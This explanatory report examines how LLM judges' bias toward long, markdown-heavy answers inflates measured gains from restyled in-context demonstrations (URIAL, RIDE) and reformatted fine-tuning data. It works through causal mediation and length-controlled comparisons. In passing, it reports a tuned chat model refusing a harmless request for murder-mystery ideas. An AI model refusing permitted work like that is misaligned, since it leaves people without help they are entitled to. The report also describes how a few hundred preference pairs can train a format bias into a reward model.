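# Length and Markdown Preference in Judges, and What It Does to Measured Gains from Restyled Demonstrations and Reformatted Data

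## Why a change of style is hard to score

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Developers usually turn one into a chat assistant in two stages. The first yields a base model, which has learned only to continue text. In the second, alignment tuning, they train the base model on example answers and on people's choices between answers, until it responds to requests as an assistant would. Since 2023 researchers have reported that a simpler method gives much of the visible benefit of alignment tuning. They rewrite a few example answers in an assistant's style and show them to a base model, whose own answers then score much better. The scores come from another language model or from human raters, and both often favour long answers with lists, headings and bold text. It is hard to say how much of the improvement would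 remain without that preference, partly because the question has more than one meaning.

### From a base model to a restyled answer

A base model that receives a question may produce anything that could plausibly follow a question on a page. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual failures: the model repeats the question, makes up further questions, adds background to the question, or answers in a way people do not much like. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the last. Zheng and colleagues asked for three examples of how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life. The base model LLaMA-13B produced three near-identical lines about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, which they had made by training LLaMA-13B on conversations, produced a numbered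 list on interest rates, inflation and employment, with an explanation under each. The second answer is longer, tidier and plainly more useful. These properties tend to occur together, which makes a change of style hard to score.

Demonstrations offer a way to get such answers without any training. A demonstration is an example question with its answer, placed in the prompt ahead of the real question, and the base model carries on the pattern. In one of the demonstrations that Lin and colleagues used, the question asks for common types of renewable energy. A plain answer names them and stops: solar energy, wind energy and so on. The restyled answer, condensed and reworded, goes roughly like this:

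> Hello! Of course. Here are some widely used kinds of renewable energy:
>
> 1. Solar energy: panels turn sunlight into electricity, without noise or pollution.
> 2. Wind energy: turbines turn moving air into mechanical power, which can pump water or supply homes.
> 3. Hydropower: generators capture the energy of falling or fast-flowing water.
> 4. Geothermal energy: heat from underground warms buildings or drives generators.
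> 5. Biomass energy: plant and animal matter holds energy from the sun, and people burn it or make fuel from it.
>
> Every one of these has strengths and drawbacks, but together they are the best hope for sustainable energy. Do ask if you have more questions!

The original runs to more than 200 words, while the plain version has only a handful. It has a numbered layout and a friendly tone, but it also explains how each source works, where the plain answer only names it. The explanation helps a reader who wanted to understand the sources, but not one who only wanted their names. The same is true of another demonstration in URIAL, Lin and colleagues' set, in which a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole money. A basic answer would be a one-line refusal. The restyled answer also refuses, but it adds sympathy and advice to go to the authorities, so "restyling" is a loose name for a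 change that also adds substance.

Researchers also restyle training data. They rewrite the answers in a set of examples into a fixed layout, then fine-tune (further train) a model on them. The new style can also be shorter. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned a model on 519 answers rewritten to be short and free of lists. On 637 other prompts, the share of the model's answers with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and the median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152.

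### Judges, scores and win rates

Researchers can't mark open-ended answers against a key, so they use raters. Human raters are slow and expensive, and the standard substitute is now the LLM judge, a language model that receives a question and either scores a single answer or picks the better of two. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. This result made LLM judges credible, but a judge can agree with humans and still share their biases. Zheng and colleagues also describe a "verbosity bias", in which a judge favours the longer answer even when it is less clear or less accurate.

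Lin and colleagues had judges score each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. They separated these aspects partly because they thought a single verdict on overall quality tends to favour longer outputs for unclear reasons. The separate scores show which aspects account for a gain. But the instructions to the judge define clarity by how well structured the answer is, depth by its level of detail, and engagement by a human-like tone. These definitions nearly describe the restyling recipe, so a judge that follows them faithfully will reward restyled answers.

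The other common measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against a fixed baseline model's answers. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, has 805 instructions. For each one, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, so 50% means parity. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how much length can change the win rate. They changed only one instruction in the prompt of the baseline model, a version of GPT-4. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible, although its abilities were the same in both runs.

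Length influences people too. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A restyled answer, which is longer and has more markdown (the plain-text marks that display as headings, bullets and bold type), can therefore get a better verdict whether or not it is more useful.

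### Mediators and confounders

In causal terms restyling is a treatment and the verdict is an outcome. The one reaches the other by at least two routes:

```
restyling  →  more words, more markdown     →  verdict
restyling  →  different content and tone    →  verdict
```

Length and markdown are steps on the first route, which makes them what statisticians call mediators. *Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* (2021) gives a practical test for a mediator, which is whether holding the variable fixed while the cause changes would remove the part of the effect that runs through it. A confounder, by contrast, influences both the treatment and the outcome, and so creates an association between them that the treatment did not produce. If a researcher tried the restyled prompt on easy questions and the plain prompt on hard ones, difficulty would be a confounder. Length cannot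 be a confounder when every question gets both prompts, because the researcher chooses the prompt before the model writes its answer.

Researchers who study judges use the terms "confounder" and "mediator" loosely. *MedArena* (2026), which compares models by clinicians' votes, examines length, headers, lists, bold text and citations under the title "Confounder analysis" and uses the phrase "superficial attributes". Dubois and colleagues call length a known confounder in their abstract and an undesirable mediator when they describe their method. "Mediator" is the correct term, but whether the mediator is undesirable is a separate judgement that a causal diagram cannot settle.

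The label matters because adjusting for a confounder removes an error from the estimate, while adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls the latter over-control bias. *DoWhy* (2021) gives an example in which an analyst mistakes a mediator for a confounder, adjusts for it, and gets a precise estimate of zero when the true total effect is 10. The analyst can't detect this mistake from the data alone, and needs either outside knowledge of what causes what or a randomised experiment.

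### Total and direct effects

Controlling for length is not necessarily wrong, but it answers a different question. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) distinguishes the total effect of a treatment from its direct effect. The total effect is the difference the treatment makes by every route, which an ordinary randomised comparison measures. The direct effect is the difference that remains when the intermediate variables are held fixed. In Pearl's example of a discrimination case, the court wants to know whether the employer would have treated an applicant of the other sex with the same qualifications in the same way. The court is not considering any effect of sex on the qualifications themselves.

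Write $Y$ for the verdict, $Z$ for length and markdown, and use the subscripts 1 and 0 for the restyled and the plain prompt. Averaging over questions, Pearl's definitions become:

- total effect: $E(Y_1) - E(Y_0)$
- controlled direct effect at level $z$: $E(Y_{1,z}) - E(Y_{0,z})$
- natural direct effect: $E(Y_{1,Z_0}) - E(Y_0)$

The controlled direct effect is the effect of restyling when both answers are held to the same length and layout, say 150 words and no list. The natural direct effect is the effect when each restyled answer has the length and layout that the plain answer to the same question would have had. In a linear system the two are equal. Otherwise the controlled effect depends on the length and layout the researcher chooses. This is plausible for style because a friendly opening and a closing summary can hardly do much in a twenty-word answer. The length-controlled win rate,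 which a regression predicts for the case where both answers are equally long, estimates a controlled direct effect. Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length comparison among their limitations, as a simplifying assumption about what one wants to know.

Han's study has an example with real numbers, though the outcome there is a count and not a judge's verdict. Han measured how often the model, when asked about securities, volunteered the warnings that Korean industry rules call for, such as that investors may lose their principal. After the style training it did so about 22 percentage points less often. Han first adjusted for length by regression, and the estimated effect changed sign. Han threw that result out, on the ground that length was itself a consequence of the training, and instead instructed both versions of the model to write to a set length. At 400 and 800 characters the gap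 was 3 to 5 points. At 100 and 200 characters it was indistinguishable from zero. That makes one total effect and a different direct effect for different lengths. (Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced which answers in this part of the study, so the numbers are better as an illustration than as a finding.)

*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* warns of a further problem with estimating a direct effect from existing answers. If something influences both the mediator and the outcome, adjustment can bias even the direct effect. For instance, a question that invites a long, itemised answer may also be one the model handles well. The alternative is to edit the answers, but it is hard to change only the style. Zheng and colleagues remark that one cannot easily rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. *RATE* (2024) studied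 reward models, which score answers during training, by having a language model make answers longer or shorter while changing "nothing" else. The estimated effect of length differed when the comparison used rewrites of rewrites instead of single rewrites, a sign that rewriting itself had introduced other changes. Cutting answers also changes more than their length. When Han trimmed training answers at sentence boundaries, the share with a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%, and the share with a hedge from 51.5% to 23.5%.

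### When structure helps the reader

The choice between total and direct effect matters because there is good reason to think that length and layout sometimes help readers. *Construction of Cognitive Maps to Improve Reading Performance by Text Signaling* summarises research on headings, summaries, bold type and similar signals, which add no content but, according to that research, help readers understand and retain a text. If the same holds for a chatbot's answers, a judge who prefers the well-laid-out answer is scoring it correctly, and a control for format subtracts a real benefit. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, greater length only raised participants' confidence.

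Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found the same ambiguity in 137,293 votes from a French public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Presentation may sway users regardless of content, or stronger models may write better-structured answers. Adjusting for style removes a bias in the first case and a sign of quality in the second, and it is impossible to tell from the votes how much of each is present. The adjusted rankings also did not agree better with independent tests of ability than the unadjusted ones did. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation and holds content fixed could separate the two effects.

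The raw and the controlled gain can be treated as the two ends of a range containing the true gain in usefulness only if the judge is fair about content and extra length never makes an answer worse for the reader. Someone who asked a quick question and got five numbered paragraphs may be worse off than either figure suggests.

### The surviving gain

The raw gain is the restyled version's score minus the plain version's. The surviving gain is the same difference after controlling for length or style. Dividing the surviving gain by the raw gain gives the share of the measured improvement that remains under the control.

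*MeditronFO* (2026) provides figures for estimating how much of a gain remains when answers have similar lengths, although it studies medical fine-tuning, not restyling. An LLM judge compared each fine-tuned model with the model it started from, first on all questions and then only on those where the two answers had similar lengths. The fine-tuned Apertus-70B won 89.1% of all comparisons and 85.8% of the similar-length ones. Its lead over an even 50% fell from 39.1 points to 35.8, so about nine-tenths of the lead remained. EuroLLM-22B's win rate fell from 59.0% to 45.5%, which turned a 9-point lead into a 4.5-point deficit. These are rough estimates, since for four of the models only 6 to 50 questions had answers of similar length.

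Surviving gains are measured in the units of their tests, and these units can't be converted into one another, so half a point of rating, ten points of win rate and ten points of accuracy cannot be ranked together. A rating from 1 to 5 has a ceiling, and nobody has shown that its steps are equal. A win rate depends on the baseline and on how often the model already beats it. In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, switching from concise to detailed answers changed the win rate of the GPT-4 version by 41.4 points and that of the much weaker alpaca-7b by 0.9, probably in part because the win rate of a model that loses nearly every comparison is hard to change. Accuracy counts answers that match a key, so a friendly opening doesn't raise it. The share of the raw gain that survives is a little easier to compare across tests, provided that the raw gain was large enough for the ratio to be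 meaningful.

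## Published gains from restyled demonstrations, and the answer lengths beside them

In December 2023 Lin and colleagues published URIAL, the prompt that contains the renewable-energy answer quoted earlier. In February 2025 Hua, Qu and colleagues published *RIDE*, in which they tried to explain why such prompts work and to improve on URIAL. Neither team adjusted its scores for length, so neither reported how much of its gain would remain after that adjustment. But both gave the average number of words per answer beside most of their scores, and some prompts that score very differently produce answers of almost the same length. Comparing those prompts gives a rough idea of how much of the gain length could explain.

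### The URIAL prompt

Lin and colleagues first compared base models with their tuned versions. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, the tuned version of Meta's Llama-2-7B, write answers, then checked which word fragment the base model would have chosen at each position. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The fragments that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "However", "Remember", or the "1" that opens a list. Lin and colleagues inferred that alignment tuning mostly teaches a writing style, and that a few well-chosen examples might teach it without training.

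URIAL (short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment") is a fixed text of 671 words with three demonstrations. Two are the renewable-energy answer and the refusal to help torture a friend. In the third, a detective wants to get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The answer opens with a greeting, lists six numbered techniques, includes a warning that coercion is illegal, and offers further help. The recipe for ordinary questions is to restate the question in a friendly way, give numbered points of the form "topic: details", and close with a short summary.

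Lin and colleagues put a system prompt before URIAL's demonstrations, a set of general instructions adapted from Llama-2-chat. The instructions are to write answers that are "well-structured", give "detailed information" and have "an engaging tone". The plain demonstrations used for comparison came without these instructions, so any gain over them reflects both the system prompt and the restyling.

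### How Lin and colleagues scored it

Of the test's 1,000 questions, 800 are ordinary ones that Lin and colleagues took from AlpacaEval, Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench, and LIMA, an earlier study of fine-tuning on a small set of examples. The other 200 are harmful or malicious requests. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary questions on every aspect except safety, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the harmful requests on safety alone. The headline figure is the unweighted average of all six aspects, so safety makes up a sixth of it, although the safety scores come from different questions and a different judge.

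Human annotators checked a sample of GPT-4's written reasons and approved 94.1% of them. That is weaker support than it sounds, because people tend to accept a plausible reason once they have read it. One of the paper's own examples shows the kind of error this check could miss. A user asks for a fresh twist for a murder mystery, and Llama-2-70B with URIAL lists ten. The last five repeat one sentence with only the final noun changed, so the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4 gave this answer 5 on every aspect and credited it with "10 unique ideas", though a stricter reader would count about six.

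Lin and colleagues scored the aspects separately partly to avoid the length bias of overall win rates. This does not remove the bias, because a judge that favours long answers can also score them higher on depth and helpfulness.

### Reading the scores beside the word counts

The table gives some of their results. "No examples" means the base model received only the question in a simple template. For "retrieved examples", a search program picked the three most similar questions, with their answers, from a pool of 800,000. The column without safety gives the mean of the other five aspects.

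| Model and prompt | Six-aspect average | Without safety | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no examples | 2.90 | 3.16 | 162 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain examples | 3.18 | 3.42 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B, retrieved examples | 3.72 | 4.03 | 157 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.34 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (tuned) | 4.47 | 4.36 | 247 |
| Llama-2-70B, no examples | 3.33 | 3.70 | 167 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL with one example | 4.62 | 4.57 | 155 |
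| Llama-2-70B, URIAL | 4.74 | 4.69 | 171 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat (tuned) | 4.67 | 4.60 | 258 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.63 | 4.58 | 186 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL with eight examples | 4.62 | 4.54 | 161 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (tuned) | 4.44 | 4.38 | 155 |

On Llama-2-7B, moving from plain examples to URIAL raised the average score by 1.15 points and more than doubled the length of the answers. Taken alone, these changes strongly suggest length bias, but about a third of the rise in score comes from safety, which went from 1.97 to 4.29. Outside safety, the largest increases were in engagement (1.42) and depth (1.21), the aspects whose definitions are closest to the restyling recipe. Factuality rose by 0.60 and clarity by 0.48.

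But the same model wrote 162 words per answer when it had no examples, nearly twice as many as with plain examples, and scored lower. GPT-4 was clearly not scoring answers on length alone. Many of those words were probably worthless, since a base model without examples tends to repeat the question or invent new ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4 gave higher scores to the longer of two sensible answers.

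The retrieved examples are a better comparison. They came from a pool that Lin and colleagues had built to contain longer answers. With them, the model's answers rose to 157 words and its score excluding safety was 4.03, two-thirds of the way from plain examples to URIAL. URIAL scored 0.32 points higher, with answers that were 28% longer. Nobody restyled the retrieved examples for this purpose, but part of the pool came from UltraChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations in which some answers are already numbered lists. So longer examples on similar topics, in a partly assistant-like style, produced most of the gain on ordinary questions.

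For Llama-2-70B the lengths almost match. With no examples the model averaged 167 words and scored 3.33, and with URIAL it averaged 171 words and scored 4.74. Four or five extra words can't account for 1.41 points. Nor is the gap only a matter of refusing harmful requests: without safety it is still a full point, from 3.70 to 4.69. The version of URIAL with only the renewable-energy example makes the case stronger, since its answers were 7% *shorter* than those with no examples and scored 0.87 points higher without safety. (It also scored 4.88 on safety, against 1.50, although it contained no refusal to imitate. The system prompt or the general manner of an assistant must have produced most of that rise.)

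This is good evidence that URIAL does something other than lengthen answers, but poor evidence about restyling in particular, because Lin and colleagues didn't report results for plain examples on the 70B model. Any three sensible examples might have produced part of the gain by getting the model to answer the question and then stop. On the 7B model, plain examples scored only 0.26 points higher than no examples when safety is excluded, which suggests that this part is modest, but the answers with plain examples were also much shorter.

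### Against tuned models, and in front of people

URIAL also did well against alignment-tuned models, and the word counts are mostly evidence against length as the explanation. On Llama-2-70B, it beat the tuned chat model by 0.07 points with answers a third shorter. On Mistral-7B, it beat the tuned version by 0.19 points with answers 20% longer, but with eight examples instead of three, it still led by 0.18 with answers only 4% longer. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 4.75, higher than every open model in the test, with answers of 154 words.

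Lin and colleagues also showed pairs of answers to human annotators, using 100 questions drawn at random from the test. The annotators could choose either answer or call them equal:

| Pair | URIAL better | Tuned model better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with URIAL, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.0% | 8.9% | 71.1% |
| Llama-2-70B with URIAL, Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.5% | 8.4% | 75.1% |

Most verdicts were ties, and URIAL won about two-thirds of the rest. For the 70B pair, annotators preferred the model with shorter answers, if the sampled answers were typical of the whole test. One reason may be that the tuned model sometimes refused harmless requests. It refused the murder mystery, for example, warning that such stories could have a negative impact on people. Annotators compared URIAL only with tuned models, not with plain examples, so the gain from restyling rests on the judges' scores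 alone. Later work, including *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), tested URIAL on more base models.

### RIDE and the effect of each style

Lin and colleagues wrote their demonstrations by hand and didn't measure which features mattered. Hua and colleagues tried to do so with a quantity they call value impact. They have a base model $P$ answer a question $q$ once without any demonstration and once with a single demonstration $c$. A judge, GPT-4o, scores both answers on an aspect $v$, and the value impact is the average difference over a set of questions $Q$:

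$$\overline{\delta_c^v} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big[v(P(q,c)) - v(P(q))\big]$$

A value impact of 0.5 on clarity means the demonstration raised the clarity score by half a point on average. $Q$ consists of 50 questions set aside from Lin and colleagues' test. The candidate demonstrations came from UltraChat and from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests a model should refuse.

They then described the style of the best candidate for each aspect, which is how "lengthy" got onto their list of beneficial styles. The candidate with the highest value impact on depth (0.60) was a long letter asking a landlord to repair a window. A numbered recipe for French-press coffee scored 0.59. The letter also lowered clarity by 0.67 and engagement by 0.83, so it was a weak basis for recommending length.

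The next experiment was more informative. They took the 20 best candidates from UltraChat and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in several ways: in three parts (introduction, list, summary), at greater length with the meaning unchanged, in a human-like tone, or with all three combined. These are the average value impacts:

| Aspect | Unchanged | Three-part | Lengthy | Human-like | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
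| Helpfulness | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.69 |
| Factuality | 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Depth | 0.19 | −0.42 | 0.42 | −0.57 | 0.74 |
| Engagement | −0.56 | −1.63 | −1.47 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| Clarity | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Safety | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Average of the six | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

Lengthening alone raised the value impact on helpfulness from 0.26 to 1.60, which is 94% of the combined style's rise. It also had the largest effect of any style on factuality, although the rewriting was meant only to add detail, not to correct anything. But it accounts for less than a quarter of the combined style's improvement in the overall average, because it made answers less engaging and slightly less clear. So longer demonstrations can produce a good part of what GPT-4o scored as helpfulness, while engagement and clarity depend on other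 features.

The table has no word counts for the resulting answers, and longer examples don't necessarily produce longer answers. When Han fine-tuned a model on answers cut to the length of the short style, the model's own answers stayed as long as before, at a median of about 1,300 characters. Fine-tuning differs from prompting, but this result suggests that the length of a model's examples may not reliably predict the length of its answers.

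For requests that a model should refuse, the best style was a refusal with a reason and some constructive advice. It had a value impact of 2.19 on safety, against 0.31 for the combined style. Hua and colleagues therefore built three sets of three demonstrations, using a search that swapped candidates in and out according to their value impact:

- RIDE_f has three informative answers in the combined style.
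- RIDE_fs_uni has two of these and one safety example, also in the combined style.
- RIDE_fs_hyb has the same two and a safety example in the refusal style.

Starting from the candidates with the highest value impact added little. When Hua and colleagues instead picked candidates at random and applied the same rewriting and search, the resulting sets had more than 90% as much value impact.

The rewriting prompt for the "Combined" style required the listed points to be "lengthy and sufficiently detailed". Two of the three answers in RIDE_f, on French-press coffee and on the environmental effects of mining, were already numbered lists of seven points. Rewriting added a greeting and a summary to each and made the points longer. The point on mining regulations, for instance, grew from two sentences to four, the last of which adds only that companies are held accountable. The third answer, on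 the taste of durian, went from a single paragraph to a five-point list with a new point on aftertaste.

### Plain and restyled examples at similar length

Hua and colleagues first compared their sets with URIAL and several simpler prompts on the remaining questions of Lin and colleagues' test. For Llama-2-7B their table contains something that Lin and colleagues' lacks, which is plain and restyled examples that produce answers of similar length:

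| Prompt for Llama-2-7B | Average without safety | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|
| URIAL's system prompt only | 3.12 | 212 |
| Plain examples | 3.46 | 225 |
| URIAL | 4.10 | 240 |
| RIDE_fs_hyb | 4.10 | 238 |

The first row helps with the earlier worry about the system prompt. The prompt alone left the model far below URIAL, so the examples must account for most of the difference. The second row is the closest either study comes to a length-matched test of restyling. Both restyled sets beat the plain examples by about 0.65 points with only 6 or 7% more words. In Lin and colleagues' table, the corresponding gain was 0.92 points with 130% more words. The two gains can't be directly compared because the judges and the plain examples differ, but a gain of 0.65 points at nearly equal length is hard to attribute to length.

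It could still be partly due to layout. The plain examples were the two informative candidates with the highest value impact and one safety example, so they may have included lists, but not the greeting and closing summary of the combined style. They were also different examples from those in URIAL. The paper prints its unrestyled examples under the same system prompt as the restyled ones, so the system prompt was probably the same in this comparison too.

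On this test, RIDE_fs_hyb was clearly ahead of URIAL only on Mistral-7B, where it scored 4.60 against 4.50 and its answers were 18% longer. It scored 4.16 against URIAL's 4.15 on Llama-2-7B, and 3.48 against 3.51 on OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its answers on those two models were slightly shorter than URIAL's.

### Did quality rise without added length?

Hua and colleagues ran a second comparison on the AlpacaEval questions and stated that RIDE improves the quality of answers "without increasing length". The scores here are averages of the five aspects other than safety. (The paper's abstract attaches the best gain on this test, 0.22, to Lin and colleagues' test, and the 0.10 from that test to AlpacaEval.)

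| Base model | Demonstrations | Score | Gain over URIAL | Words | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | URIAL | 4.34 | | 197 | |
| | RIDE_f | 4.56 | 0.22 | 277 | 41% |
| | RIDE_fs_uni | 4.52 | 0.18 | 277 | 41% |
| | RIDE_fs_hyb | 4.47 | 0.13 | 251 | 28% |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL | 3.99 | | 239 | |
| | RIDE_f | 4.08 | 0.09 | 264 | 10% |
| | RIDE_fs_uni | 4.00 | 0.01 | 265 | 11% |
| | RIDE_fs_hyb | 3.98 | −0.01 | 243 | 2% |
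| OLMo-7B | URIAL | 3.56 | | 203 | |
| | RIDE_f | 3.62 | 0.06 | 209 | 3% |
| | RIDE_fs_uni | 3.61 | 0.05 | 199 | −2% |
| | RIDE_fs_hyb | 3.60 | 0.04 | 192 | −6% |

The claim is wrong about RIDE_f and URIAL. RIDE_f produced longer answers than URIAL on all three models, and its lead was largest where the extra length was largest. Hua and colleagues point instead to RIDE_f outscoring RIDE_fs_uni by 0.08 points on Llama-2-7B and 0.04 on Mistral-7B, with answers that were shorter by 1.5 and 0.5 words respectively. This shows that two sets of demonstrations can score differently at nearly the same length, but it has no bearing on whether length helped RIDE beat URIAL.

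Their other argument is better. On OLMo-7B, both sets with a safety example slightly beat URIAL with slightly shorter answers, so length can't explain those gains. But the gains are 0.05 and 0.04 points on a five-point scale, reported without margins of error. OLMo is also an awkward test case, because its input window was too small for the RIDE prompts and Hua and colleagues had to delete some list items from the demonstrations at random. That may be one reason the answers were short.

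RIDE's gain over URIAL averages 0.18 points in the three comparisons on Mistral-7B, where its answers have 37% more words. In the six comparisons on the other two models, the gain averages 0.04 points, with 3% more words. Longer answers could explain most of RIDE's advantage, but the same pattern would appear if Mistral, the strongest of the three models, had more to add when the demonstrations encouraged detail.

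The scores for the separate aspects fit either reading. On Mistral-7B, the largest rise from URIAL to RIDE_f was in depth, at 0.48 points, while factuality rose by 0.07. On Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, factuality fell slightly, by 0.04 and 0.02. Hua and colleagues call the five-aspect average "factuality", so they can report that RIDE_f has the best factuality on every model even though the judge rated its answers as slightly less accurate on two of them. They also report that RIDE_f answered more of the objective questions correctly, which is a separate kind of evidence. They acknowledge in their limitations section that an LLM judge may reward certain styles more than people would, and they leave human evaluation to future work.

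### The limits of average lengths

Two prompts whose answers have the same average length can still produce answers of different lengths to the same question. A base model that alternates between 30-word fragments and 300-word rambles averages 165 words, close to the average of a model that always writes about 170. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports two fine-tuned models that wrote 340 and 335 words on average, but the first gave a longer answer than the untuned baseline on 79% of prompts and the second on 89%. Such differences probably can't explain the full-point gap for Llama-2-70B, but they could easily matter for the hundredths of a point that separate RIDE from URIAL on OLMo-7B.

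Matching answers by length, question by question, is the natural improvement. Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compare each answer with a reference answer in the same length interval. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) gives its models a length budget for each message, but still cautions that this "does not establish the absence of all length-related confounding".

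Format is a larger gap, because neither Lin and colleagues nor Hua and colleagues counted lists, headings or bold text in the answers, even though numbered lists are central to both recipes. A 170-word paragraph and a 170-word list with a friendly opening count as equal in every comparison above. If GPT-4 or GPT-4o favoured the list for its appearance, the length-matched gains still include all of that preference.

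The figures also depend on who produced them. With the same URIAL prompt on Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues measured 200 words and a score of 4.33, while Hua and colleagues measured 240 words and 4.15 on nearly the same questions. URIAL's lead over Mistral-7B-Instruct was 0.19 points in the first study and 0.47 in the second. Changing the judge and settings can therefore shift the gap between two systems by more than RIDE's largest gain over URIAL on either test. All of this evidence comes from four base models, the largest being Llama-2-70B, and from judges that their developers have since replaced.

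## Experiments that change only an answer's length or format

To test a judge's preference for length or format directly, researchers take a finished answer, change only its length or format, and have the judge compare the two versions. The word counts beside URIAL's and RIDE's scores can't show how a judge would have scored the same answers in a different layout. A judge with no preference should call the two versions equal, or split its choices evenly if it has to choose. Researchers have run such tests since 2023, and the results depend heavily on the judge. Some early judges rewarded even crude padding, while the newest tend to penalize it. Most judges tested in 2025 still strongly preferred markdown.

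### Repeated lists in 2023

Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one. An answer with five points became one with ten, half of them repeats. A judge failed the item if it preferred the longer version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed 91.3% (21 of 23), and GPT-4 failed 8.7% (2 of 23). All three judges correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

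The gap between 21 failures and 2 is too large to be chance, even with so few items. But repeating a list is an obvious fault, so GPT-4's result shows that it usually noticed repetition, not that it was neutral about length. When GPT-4 judged answers for AlpacaEval, one model scored far higher with detailed answers than with concise ones. The extra length in a restyled answer is more like that added detail than like a repeated list.

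### Bold text, lists and emojis in 2024

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested format features one at a time in *From Lists to Emojis*. They had seven small chat models answer real users' prompts, then removed a given feature from answers that contained it, producing 200 pairs per feature. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the version with the feature won, counting ties as half a win. "Affirmative" means an opening such as "Sure". The last four rows are open models trained to score or rank answers.

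| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |

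GPT-4 Turbo favoured every feature, and it almost never preferred the version without one. With bold text, for instance, it chose the bold version in 80% of pairs, declared a tie in 19% and chose the plain version in 1%. Lists had the weakest effect. The list version won 44.5% of pairs and tied 53%, which works out at 71% and not the 75.8% in the main results. The affirmative opening won outright in 78%. Both features are part of the URIAL recipe, so on this evidence the "Of course" at the top of a restyled answer could matter more to the judge than the numbered list below it. (The result for links is harder to interpret, because removing a link can also remove something useful.)

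The reward models agreed about bold text but little else. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, has a weaker preference than FsfairX for bold text but a stronger one for lists, so correcting some biases can leave another one worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on edited pairs that varied length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The models leaned towards these features and often disagreed with the majority of three human raters, though further training on contrasting examples reduced the disagreement.

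Zhang and colleagues' evidence on human raters comes from votes on a public site, not from showing people the edited pairs. It suggests that people share GPT-4's preference for length, bold text and lists, though more weakly, but not its preference for emojis and links.

They also give two examples in which formatting reversed a verdict. In each, GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, then preferred A once it had bold text or a list. One question asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers reach 148.51 metres, and B was only slightly more rigorous, so the verdict was easy to reverse. The other question asks what the last word spoken at the end of the world will be, and who will say it. The formatted version of A omits some of the original text, including the sentence in which a scientist says "Oops" on realising too late what an experiment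 has done. A won despite the omission, which makes the example more striking, but the edit changed more than the format. Two examples can't show how often such reversals happen.

### How little data it takes to train in a preference

The same study shows how easily a reward model picks up a format preference. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 preference pairs and deleted those that contained the features under test. A reward model trained on the rest chose the list version of an edited pair 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one did not. When these made up 0.14% of the data, about a hundred pairs at most, the figure rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. Bold text needed more examples. The model chose the bold version 57.5% of the time before any such pairs were added, 61% when they made up 0.14% of the data,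 and 88% at 0.7%.

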